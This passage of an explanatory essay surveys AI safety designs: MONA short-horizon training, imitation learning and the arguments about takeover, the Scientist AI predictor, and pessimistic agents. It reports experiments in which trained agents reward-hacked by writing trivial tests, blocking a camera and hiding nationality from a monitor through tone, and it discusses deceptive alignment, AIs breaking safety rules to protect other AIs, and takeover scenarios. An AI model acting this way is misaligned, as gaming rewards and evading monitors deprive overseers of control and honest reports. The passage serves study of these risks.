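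The agent can recommend long projects despite its short horizon. It can describe the 900-step project within a single episode, and an operator who sees the project's merit can reward the description at once. The operator's planning horizon then matters as well as the agent's.

### Borrowing an overseer's foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned this idea into MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method for agents that act outside a sealed room. They designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two actions that achieve nothing separately, such as blocking a camera and then exploiting the fact that nobody can see.

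Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval:

choose the action a that maximizes rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here s is the current situation, rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Training adjusts each action using only its own rᴵ and rᴬ, so a success ten steps later does not reinforce the steps that led to it.

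In the example with three options, an agent with a one-step horizon compares 0.6 for ordinary work with 0 for the first step of the project. An overseer who understands the project can get the agent to start it by giving its first step at least 0.6 more approval than ordinary work. The first step of a takeover also earns 0 and gets no extra approval unless the overseer sees a good use for it, so the overseer doesn't have to recognize it as the start of a takeover. If the step appears to serve a legitimate purpose, as buying computers might, the agent may take it, but every later step needs its own approval.

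Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them up to the end of the episode. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action.

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-horizon agents, explains why this remaining incentive is hard to remove. Suppose an agent plans to write a novel full of propaganda in favour of AI. A supervisor who reads the novel may be persuaded by it and approve. One who doesn't read it can't predict its effects well, and if supervisors disapprove whenever they are unsure, the agent can do only things with obvious and immediate benefits.

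### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In the two that used language models, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether a reward at the second step could reinforce what the model did at the first step.

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the fraction of these tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and repeated the training ten times with each method. They also told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it otherwise solved these problems too well for training to improve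 it.

The ordinarily trained agent learned to write easy tests. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. In this case, the short horizon lowered the measured reward but made the agent more useful, since its programs did better than the ordinary agent's on good tests that neither had seen.

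The second environment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. By design, every Welsh applicant deserved acceptance and every English applicant rejection, while the applicant's finances pointed to the right answer only 70% of the time. Each correct decision earned 1 and each wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

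The ordinary agent scored higher than that and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants in a more negative tone and to read that tone when deciding. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's performance fell sharply. MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. The monitor contributed little to this result. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in the tone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short horizon removed the incentive to pass on the information, but weak evidence that an overseer's approval can guide an agent through a long task.

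Camera Dropbox, the third environment, is a better test of approval. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can use one box to block the camera's view and then push both boxes in. For approval, Farquhar and colleagues calculated how well a policy that behaved as intended would do from each position. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in their released data, ordinary training ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

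Because the grid was small, the researchers could also vary the horizon. Longer horizons made hacking more common. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task at all, though some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could safely be. This matches the discount example, where a slower takeover left more room for the project.

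Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction game, in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored such deals but didn't settle on them under either ordinary training or MONA, so the game couldn't show whether MONA helps prevent them.

### When the overseer cannot see a plan's merit

MONA mainly loses capability when a good plan looks bad to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move first looked like a blunder to top players and later proved brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have given the move low approval, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. The same restriction prevents the agent from learning a harmful plan that nobody understands.

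AlphaGo could safely learn Move 37 because the rules of Go define winning exactly. An incomprehensible plan that earns a high reward in the real world might be brilliant or might exploit a flaw in the reward, and people may not be able to tell which.

An agent trained with MONA can still do things its overseer couldn't. Suppose approval equals the reward an expert would go on to collect after each possible action. The agent then picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that does this at every step collects at least as much reward as the expert, or as a perfect imitator of the expert. If approval instead equals the reward the best possible policy would go on to collect, MONA finds an optimal policy for that reward. But if the reward is flawed, this kind of approval would encourage reward hacking too. For MONA to be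 safe, approval has to reflect what people want, as it did in Camera Dropbox.

Letting overseers observe results to improve their foresight can bring the hacking back. In one version of the loan experiment, approval for a summary depended on the decision that a separate, unchanging model made after reading it. The agent learned to write in a tone that led this model to use nationality without the overseer's knowledge. A prediction market could fail in the same way, because traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why they predicted it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that overseers judge how useful an action seems without watching what follows. This is less restrictive than asking whether the overseers could complete the plan themselves, since judging a plan is usually easier than carrying it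 out.

Heath tested a source of approval that needs fewer resources in Camera Dropbox. Two simple classifiers learned from examples to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to hacking, and the difference between their predictions served as approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. That run had 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments had about a million, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. The result therefore shows that poor approval or too little training can destroy an agent's usefulness, but it is weak evidence about whether learned approval would remain safe in a competent agent.

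MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming experiment, an agent could have written a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Steps therefore have to be small enough for overseers to evaluate, which may mean very small steps for a very capable agent. A shorter horizon also does not always help. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the better short-term choice happens to lead to a good outcome later. Similarly, a myopic agent could complete the first half of a reward hack by chance and then find the second half within its horizon. They consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for such hacks. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers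 could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

### Tools that pay off beyond the horizon

Without an overseer's help, a short horizon can make a planner perform arbitrarily worse at some kinds of work. Hassoon and Dredze (2026), in *Capability-Gated Planning*, prove this for planners that choose scientific experiments by how much information they will yield, relative to their cost, within a fixed number of steps. Building a microscope yields no information about a cell, but it makes experiments possible that do, and these may be beyond the planner's horizon.

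Suppose a planner looks two steps ahead and wants to answer a yes-or-no question with 99% confidence. It can run a weak test that takes 1 unit of effort and gives the right answer 51% of the time. It can also build three tools, each of which takes 3 units and requires the one before, and then run an exact test that takes 1 unit. The second route takes 10 units in total. But within two steps, building the first tool appears to use 3 units for nothing, while the weak test always provides a little information. The planner therefore runs the weak test and then faces the same choice again, so it never builds the first tool and the exact test stays more than two steps away. Reaching 99% confidence takes about 5,600 weak tests on average. If the weak test were right only 50.5% of the time, the planner would need about four times as many.

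More generally, the theorem shows that for any fixed lookahead and any factor, however large, there is a problem on which the planner's cost is at least that many times the minimum. A longer lookahead would solve any one of these problems, but a longer chain of tools would make the planner fail again. Occasional random choices would eventually start the chain, but Hassoon and Dredze show that adding enough useless tools makes the cost of this approach arbitrarily high too.

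They also ran simulations in which planners had to work out the function of a hidden circuit within a budget of 30 units. The route that used the fewest units required two tools, which took 3 units each. A planner that maximized the information from its next step failed in all 100 trials and never built a tool. A planner that also counted the units needed for missing tools succeeded in all 100, using 9.2 units on average. It didn't have to search further ahead because it had a map of which tools each experiment required.

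Hassoon and Dredze don't claim that real research often has this structure, and their theorem doesn't cover planners that give separate credit for acquiring tools. An overseer's approval could provide that credit if the overseer knew what the first tool was for. The theorem is relevant to takeover because building tools and gathering power both give up something now for more options later. A horizon that ends before those options become useful rules out both, but a planner or overseer with information about what each tool is for has some chance of distinguishing tool-building from power-gathering.

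### Does short-sighted training produce a short-sighted agent?

All of these designs assume that the finished agent cares only about rewards within its horizon. This is true of the boxed agent by definition, because its designers write the calculation that chooses its actions. Training a neural network on short-term rewards does not guarantee this. *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that myopic training may not produce myopic cognition. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model could have acquired other goals before MONA training, and could pursue reward hacks that MONA gives it no incentive to pursue.

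Even an agent that cares only about the present episode may act as if it cared about later ones. The essay illustrates this with a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 in this episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it, unless it reasons that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does. In that case, if it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, leaving it with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas if it refrains, its predecessor probably did too, leaving it with 0. So it refrains, and a series of agents that each care about one episode behaves like a single agent with a long horizon. The same reasoning could lead such agents to hide their aims during training for each other's benefit.

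Uncertainty about the time can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10, and the agent doesn't know which step it is at. If it thinks it is more than 10% likely to be past step 1,000, the expected loss exceeds the reward of 1 for pressing, so it won't press. An agent that can't tell training from deployment might behave well in both for this reason, or it might deceive its trainers because it expects to gain more from deployment than it risks in training.

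The essay proposes building agents that avoid these ways of reasoning by always treating their own choices as independent of other agents' choices and always feeling sure of who and when they are. The boxed agent may already meet the second condition, since it plans with only its most probable world-model. One reader objected that this wouldn't help if that model were itself strange, such as one in which the agent lives in a simulation. Another thought that, as long as training includes enough similar situations, current methods already discourage the cooperation in the button example because they reinforce individual actions, not whole policies. That reader was less confident that the habit would last, since an agent with long-term values might change itself after enough thought.

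## Imitating people and predicting without pursuing goals

An imitation learner learns to act as its demonstrators would, and it has no reward to maximize. In the earlier example, a short horizon could not separate an honest project that takes 900 steps from a takeover that takes 1,000. Imitation separates them easily, because people often carry out long projects and no person has ever taken over the world.

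An imitator's training data record what people did in many situations. For each record, a neural network receives the situation and returns a probability for every possible action. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the action the person took. Language models are first trained this way, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the action. After training, the imitator receives a new situation and draws an action from its probabilities.

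### The argument from human behaviour

Cohen and Hutter argued in AI Magazine in November 2025 that an advanced AI trained to imitate people should be unlikely to take control of humanity and let everyone die. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who gained it would then accept human extinction. Anyone could therefore tell an imitator that did both apart from a person, and training pushes imitators toward being indistinguishable from people.

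The usual training loss roughly indicates how strongly training discourages a network from doing things no person would do. The loss for each decision is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the person's actual action. If the network assigns a total probability q to actions no person would take, its average loss exceeds a perfect imitator's by at least −ln(1 − q), which is about q when q is small. Training will easily correct a network with q = 10%, but if q is one in a million, the penalty is about a millionth per decision and training may never eliminate those actions.

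Rare errors like these are fairly harmless if they are unrelated, because a takeover needs many steps that fit together. Twenty independent one-in-a-million errors in a row have a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰. A takeover becomes a real possibility only if something coordinates the errors. Most of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter rebut involve a hidden planner that would do this.

### Could a planner inside the imitator take over?

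In his Attention Director Argument (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky reasons that predicting people is difficult, so a good predictor has to decide what to pay attention to. On this account, a subroutine that makes those decisions well has the goal of predicting accurately. Controlling humanity would give it more computing power to serve that goal, so it would try to seize control.

Cohen and Hutter reply that control over humanity mainly helps with long-term goals, whereas this subroutine only has to finish the current prediction. They also doubt that it would ever treat the outside world as something it can affect. Engineers build computers so that a running calculation doesn't disturb anything else, so everything the subroutine has experienced fits a simple model in which its choices affect only the calculation under way. A second model, in which its choices alter a physical computer on Earth,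 is more complicated and fits no better. The imitator already has to understand Earth and its computers, but planning also requires predictions about actions the subroutine never takes. A description of Earth includes only the actions it does take, so the second model needs an added rule linking each possible choice to the state of one particular machine.

This reply is in slight tension with Cohen's argument about the box and the camera, in which an agent that understands cameras and computers takes seriously the idea that its reward comes through such a device. But the rewarded agent could gain decades of higher reward if that idea is right, while the subroutine gains nothing from events after its calculation ends. The point about short-term goals therefore seems stronger than the point about simplicity.

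Yudkowsky's Rational Subroutine Argument (2023) is that an imitator able to simulate people making plans must itself contain the ability to plan, and that this ability could discover the advantages of controlling people. Cohen and Hutter answer that human planning is a bit lazy and nothing like planning that uses every available resource. More importantly, a planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. Returning a plan to manufacture computers by sending emails does not send any emails. Producing a plan would also carry it out only if the routine were choosing what to write into the memory of the computer it runs on, and imitating a person never requires that calculation.

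The Deceptive Alignment Argument adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that uses examples from reinforcement learning. In the argument, a subagent with its own long-term goal forms inside the network. It knows that training will alter it if it predicts badly, so it imitates people perfectly until training ends and then pursues its goal.

Cohen and Hutter raise two difficulties. First, the subagent would need to believe that it is part of a program on Earth, that its present output affects its future parameters, and that its later output will affect the world. None of these beliefs improves a prediction, so training doesn't select for them. Second, the subagent contributes nothing. Some other part of the network must already work out what a person would do, and during training the subagent only approves the result. A constant "yes" would work as well, so training should gradually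 put the subagent's parameters to better use. The subagent cannot prevent this, because it can only approve the prediction or spoil it, and spoiling it would change its parameters too.

They don't consider this argument conclusive, since it depends on how engineers build the network. If the same parameters both imitate and decide whether to imitate, the pressure on the subagent is less direct. The reply also applies only to pure imitation, and developers usually add reinforcement learning to language models afterwards.

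### Could the imitator misread its data?

David Krueger argued in 2019 that "achieve X in the best possible way" can be a simpler description than "achieve X as a person would" (the Simplicity of Optimality Argument). An imitator that favors simple explanations might therefore model its demonstrators as optimal and try to act optimally itself. But the imitator has to explain all its data together, and a model in which people act optimally in a few special situations and like people in the rest is more complicated than one in which they always act like people. Cohen and Hutter add that if the optimal way to do something is to take over the world first to make sure of success, then no person has ever done anything optimally, and all the data contradict the hypothesis that the demonstrators did.

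Cohen and Hutter draw the Character Destiny Argument from a 2022 short story by the essayist Gwern Branwen. In the argument, an imitator of human writing comes to treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about an AI that takes over the world, and continues the story. They think this is unlikely unless somebody arranges it, though somebody could. Even then, the imitator would continue the story as a human author would, and human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a fictional villain's schemes would fail even if the novelist's word processor were connected to the internet.

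Paul Christiano's Cartesian Demon Argument (2016), which he considers only possibly correct, describes how outsiders could manipulate a good predictor. Such a predictor weighs many explanations of its data. In some of them, intelligent beings in another universe have guessed that somebody may be simulating them to make predictions. They broadcast sequences that match human behaviour so far, so that they can later insert a few well-timed "mistakes" that would influence our world.

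The beings would have to choose our world from some range of important and exploitable worlds. Cohen and Hutter point out that a predictor could choose from the same range directly, without the beings, which is a simpler explanation. Under the usual rule, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight, so if the beings took 20 bits to describe, the hypothesis with them would have about a millionth of the weight of the simpler one. If the hypothesis with the beings were simpler, people should believe it about their own lives too.

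### Human motives or human weakness

A reader of Cohen and Hutter's paper objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to. The reader wrote that there is "zero data" on how people behave when they suddenly have overwhelming power, and that some would surely use it to rule everyone else. The reader agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because they probably won't become that powerful, and thought it unwise to rely on their weakness in the long run.

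Another reader replied that people value additional resources less as they get richer, so somebody who receives $10 million has little reason to risk it for a chance at $10 trillion. The critic disagreed, and expected at least one person in ten to want the $10 trillion without other people's consent if they could keep and spend it. If that is right, an imitator that draws on the whole population might act like such a person in a tenth of its runs. Selecting demonstrators carefully would help, but nobody could test how the selected people would act with overwhelming power either.

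Both readers were fairly confident that very few people would want humanity to die out, so the objection weakens the claim about extinction less than the claim about takeover. The objection also affects how much capability designers must give up to keep imitators safe. If imitators are safe because of human motives, designers can try to make them more capable without necessarily making them dangerous, but if they are safe because of human limits, every gain in capability makes them less safe. The reply to Branwen's story clearly depends on human limits.

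### The demonstrators' ceiling

An accurate imitator does what its demonstrators would do. It can start the 900-step project if people start such projects, and it doesn't need an overseer to approve each step. But it won't find a plan that none of its demonstrators would have thought of. An imitator trained only on the Go players who first took Move 37 for a blunder would almost never have played it.

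Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this limit. Suppose k experts supply the training data, and each is equally likely to supply the answer in any situation. A perfect imitator's probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected reward is also an average:

R(imitator) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ)/k.

The imitator's performance is an average of the experts' performance, so it can't be better than the best expert's. The proof doesn't cover the case where each expert mostly answers the questions they know most about, and in that case the imitator might do better than any single expert.

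Designers can raise this ceiling by lowering the imitator's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours its most probable action. At a temperature of 1 it draws from the learned probabilities, and near 0 it almost always takes the most probable action, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Suppose three experts answer questions with four possible answers. Each knows a different third of the subject and guesses on the rest, so each is right 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2 of the time. On any question, the learned probability is 1/2 for the right answer and 1/6 for each wrong one. An imitator that draws from these probabilities is right half the time, like each expert, but one that takes the most probable answer is always right.

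Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. Using data from about a billion games on the website Lichess, they trained three models, each only on games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in a written record of the game, without being given a board or the rules. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

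At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. On such scales, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score roughly 95%. The model limited to 1500 did not surpass its limit. Better players disagree less about which move to make, and the researchers found less variety in the moves that model was trained on, so a vote had fewer individual errors to cancel out. In the weakest model, the lower temperature raised the average estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position. Much of the gain came from a few positions where a typical player might blunder.

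The safety argument mostly holds despite this kind of averaging. Always taking the most probable action makes unusual actions rarer, and a step toward world domination would be very unusual. Averaging does remove blunders, which are one reason ambitious people fail, but the models stopped improving far below the level of chess masters. Zhang and colleagues note that the effect gives no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond those of human experts.

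### Speed, copies and amplification

An imitator can also achieve more than its demonstrators without acting more cleverly at any single step. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* proposes running a faithful simulation of a person faster as hardware improves, which would in effect provide a superhuman safety researcher. A thousand copies running at a hundred times human speed would do 100,000 person-years of work in one year.

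The simulation would have to stay faithful over months and years, during which a real researcher learns and changes their mind. A network with fixed parameters, trained on much shorter records, may not change in the same way. Even if it did, the fact that no person has taken over the world would be only partial evidence that the copies wouldn't. Large groups have tried and failed, but none consisted of a thousand identical minds that could plan for a century while everyone else lived through a year. No training record includes a person in that position, so the objection about missing data fully applies. People could review the copies' work before anyone acted on it, but even if checking took only 1% as long as doing the work, reviewing one calendar year's output would take 1,000 people a year.

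In amplification, a person, or an imitator of that person, splits a hard question into parts, sends each part to a copy of the imitator and assembles the answers. Designers then train a new imitator to produce the assembled answer in one step, and repeat the process with it. If the original imitator does an hour's work per call and each round combines ten calls, the sixth new imitator does a million hours' work per call, or about 500 working years.

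Errors accumulate just as quickly. If the original imitator answers correctly 99% of the time and an assembled answer is right only when all ten parts are, the success rate falls to 90% after one round, 37% after two and almost nothing after three. The process therefore has to use some of its calls to catch mistakes.

Amplification weakens the safety argument more than averaging does. After the first round, the new imitator copies a procedure made of many imitators, and the fact that no person has taken over the world is weak evidence about such a procedure. Even if each call to an imitator does what a decent person would do, the calls together could contribute to a takeover, because a decent person who sees only a small part of a project may not know what it is for. If designers also train the next imitator only on the assembled answers that score best on some measure, they reintroduce a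 reward. Another way past the ceiling is to optimize a reward explicitly, using an imitator as the base policy. Cohen and colleagues analyse the risks of this arrangement.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Imitation reproduces human faults along with human restraint. People lie, flatter and try to stay alive, so an accurate imitator may do the same. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitated drives could explain "peer preservation", in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems even though this doesn't help their users. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't rule out such behaviour, because its conclusion is only about extinction.

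In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would try to explain what people write instead of continuing it. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. In its research overview, LawZero describes agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. Scientist AI is supposed to have a great deal of intelligence but very little goal-directedness and very few affordances.

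*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design built around a Predictor, Q, which takes a statement y and some context x and returns Q(y | x), the probability that y is true given x. Before training, another program rewrites the data to separate facts from claims. A direct measurement or a proven theorem counts as a fact. Nearly everything else is rewritten as a record that someone said it, such as "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" followed by the claim. The Predictor learns that the society made the claim and has to estimate separately whether the claim is true.

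Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a careful newspaper would have an 80% chance of printing it if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false. If the newspaper prints the claim, the probability that it is true rises, by Bayes' rule, to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or about 89%. If an advertiser has an 80% chance of printing the claim either way, its appearance in the ad is no evidence, and the probability stays at 50%. An imitator of the advertiser would repeat the claim 80% of the time.

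For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. Bengio and colleagues hope these statements will also expose much of the system's knowledge, because they are in ordinary language and have to be consistent with one another. They acknowledge that the network might contain knowledge that it cannot express in words.

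The main safety requirement is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards or selects a Predictor because of what its answers cause. Ordinary feedback on accuracy would violate this requirement. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of failing if a published forecast says 1%, because depositors stay calm, but a 95% chance if the forecast says 95%, because they panic. Both forecasts would be accurate, but a forecaster scored on accuracy could learn to bring about whichever outcome was easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues instead train on a fixed dataset and treat publication as an event whose effects the Predictor can estimate. A separate program, which people can inspect, chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts by stated criteria.

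The same Predictor also acts as a guardrail. It estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system answers and if it stays silent. The system withholds the answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. For example, if answering raised the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 would block the answer. This guardrail is closer to the narrow ban discussed earlier than a short horizon or imitation is, because it screens plans by their likely consequences. A novel plan that gathers resources can pass if the Predictor predicts no harm from it. However, Bengio and colleagues also recommend withholding answers when the Predictor's error may be large, which is most likely for unfamiliar plans.

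### What the safety theorem establishes

A Predictor could defeat its own guardrail by understating harm. The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues limits the probability that training produces such a Predictor:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

They group all possible Predictors by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor from training would be at most one in a million.

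They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to understate risk on many separate questions. If its errors were independent and it understated risk half the time, the probability of it doing so on 100 questions in a row would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. But a network's errors are rarely independent. If it wrongly classified a chemical as harmless, its risk estimates would be too low on every question about that chemical.

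The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that C is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that training without feedback about consequences gives dangerous Predictors no advantage except by accident. A hidden planner might happen to predict better, which is also the concern about imitators in the Attention Director Argument. Bengio and colleagues exclude several other dangers from the theorem, including misuse, honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, and agents that other people build around the Predictor.

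LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that accuracy and safety do not trade off, because the honesty that makes the system accurate also makes coordinated deception unlikely. Accuracy here is one kind of capability, knowledge of the world. The alignment tax could be zero for knowledge and still large for usefulness, if the system withheld many answers or could not act on what it knew.

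The claim about accuracy is also theoretical so far. It describes what happens as data and computing power grow without limit. Bengio and colleagues specify what the program that separates facts from claims must achieve, but they don't supply a finished algorithm. The design also doesn't start from an existing language model, so its builders would have to repeat a very expensive stage of training. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the work. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the organization plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The size of any alignment tax will be easier to judge then.

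### Can a tool keep up with an agent?

Branwen expects such a tax to be large. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems limited to informing people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than systems that act on their own, because every problem is fundamentally a reinforcement learning problem.

Acting can make a system better informed by letting it choose its own data. Suppose a researcher wants to find the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,000 possible doses, and each test shows whether one dose works. A system that chooses each test can halve the remaining range every time and finish in ten tests, while one that learns from randomly chosen tests needs on the order of a thousand. Similarly, a system that chooses which calculation to run next can waste less computation.

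A predictor can recover much of this advantage. Its estimates of how likely each dose is to work would show which doses it is uncertain about, and a person or a simple program could test the most informative one next. Language models also acquire most of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, so a pure predictor may know nearly as much as a system that pursues goals. The disadvantage is probably greater in work that requires thousands of quick decisions, because waiting for a person to approve each one slows the work.

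Customers would notice that delay. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that companies make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. LawZero's near-term plan partly avoids this competition, since it would sell a guardrail to people who already use agents. *AI Safety* gives an example in which an agent proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences. The agent can still do everything it could before, except carry out plans the guardrail blocks. It also keeps whatever takeover incentive it had, so safety depends entirely on the guardrail.

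### Rebuilding an agent from questions

A system that only answers questions can still recommend using an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* similarly objects that a system asked how to cure cancer might list steps that include building an agent to do it. The system could give this answer without wanting power, simply because it correctly believed the plan would work.

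Users don't even need the recommendation. They can write a short program that lists possible actions, asks the Predictor how likely each is to achieve some goal, carries out the best one, records the result and starts again:

choose the action a that maximizes Q(goal achieved | history, a).

This program is an agent that uses the Predictor as its world-model. Bengio agreed in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin that Scientist AI is more compatible with agency than his earlier presentations had suggested. LawZero is now working on agentic versions.

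The argument about the box and the camera also applies to the new agent, even though its goal is written down where people can read it. If the stated goal is to keep some number high for fifty years, an accurate Predictor will give plans that prevent interference a higher probability of success, and the program will choose them over others unless the guardrail rejects them.

A guardrail is much more likely to let a dangerous plan through when the program searches many plans. Suppose 1% of possible plans are dangerous and the guardrail misses one dangerous plan in a thousand. Among a million candidates, 10,000 are dangerous and about ten get through. If dangerous plans also tend to seem most likely to succeed, the program will probably choose one of those ten. This can happen without any deception by the Predictor, because the search itself selects plans whose dangers the Predictor happens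 to underestimate. With only 100 candidates, a dangerous plan would get through about once in a thousand searches, but the program would also be far less likely to find the best useful plans.

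## Planning for the worst plausible case

Pessimism counteracts a search's tendency to pick plans whose dangers the world-model underestimates. A pessimistic agent keeps several plausible world-models, scores each plan by the lowest reward any of them predicts, and picks the plan with the highest score. One model that predicts disaster is then enough to rule out a plan, as long as some other plan is acceptable under every model.

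Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define such an agent mathematically. It starts with a prior weight for every world-model in a very large set and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. A number β between 0 and 1 sets its degree of pessimism. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by their current weight.
2. It keeps models from the top of the ranking until their combined weight exceeds β.
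3. For every policy, it finds the kept model in which that policy's expected discounted reward is lowest.
4. It chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

In symbols, the agent chooses the policy π that maximizes

min V(π, ν) over all kept models ν,

where V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of π if ν is the true model, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

### An example with three world-models

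Suppose an agent has three world-models and a choice between a familiar action and a novel one. The table shows the reward each model predicts.

| World-model | Weight | Familiar action | Novel action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 |

At β = 0.95, model A's weight of 0.90 isn't enough, so the agent also keeps model B, which brings the total to 0.97. The novel action earns at least 0.8 under both models, more than the familiar action's 0.6, so the agent takes it. At β = 0.98, the agent has to keep model C as well. The novel action's worst result is now 0, so the agent chooses the familiar action. The novel action's expected reward over all three models is 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.866, so the agent gives up 0.266 in expected reward by refusing it.

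This calculation is the same whatever the novel action is. The agent would refuse both a new treatment that patients would welcome and the first step of a takeover, because in either case a model it kept predicts no reward. Pessimism therefore resembles the crude ban on novelty discussed earlier, with β controlling how strict it is. It is less crude in one respect, because evidence can lead the agent to accept a novel action. If further observations lowered model C's weight to 0.01, the agent would take the novel action even at β = 0.98.

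### Why a pessimist leaves the camera alone

In the magic-box example, an agent with a long enough horizon would give up one step's reward, 0.7, to test whether its reward came from the box or the camera. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses judges each plan by its worst case. If the box hypothesis is true, the test loses 0.7 and gains nothing, whereas ordinary work earns 0.7 per step under either hypothesis. Any plan that includes the test therefore has a worse worst case than ordinary work, however long the horizon. Permanently seizing the camera looks even worse, because the box hypothesis predicts low reward from a world that people no longer control. So pessimism can remove this incentive without shortening the horizon, and the agent can still choose a 900-step project if every model it keeps predicts that the project will be worthwhile.

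This works only if the agent keeps the box hypothesis. If the camera hypothesis has 90% of the weight and the box hypothesis 10%, a β of at least 0.9 is enough, but if the box hypothesis has only 0.1%, β must be at least 0.999. Ordinary experience doesn't change the ratio of the two hypotheses' weights.

Cohen and Hutter present this reasoning only as a motivation for pessimism. They write that people should take the worrying argument about seizing the reward more seriously than the reassuring one, and should demand more rigour from reassuring arguments.

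### Asking a mentor

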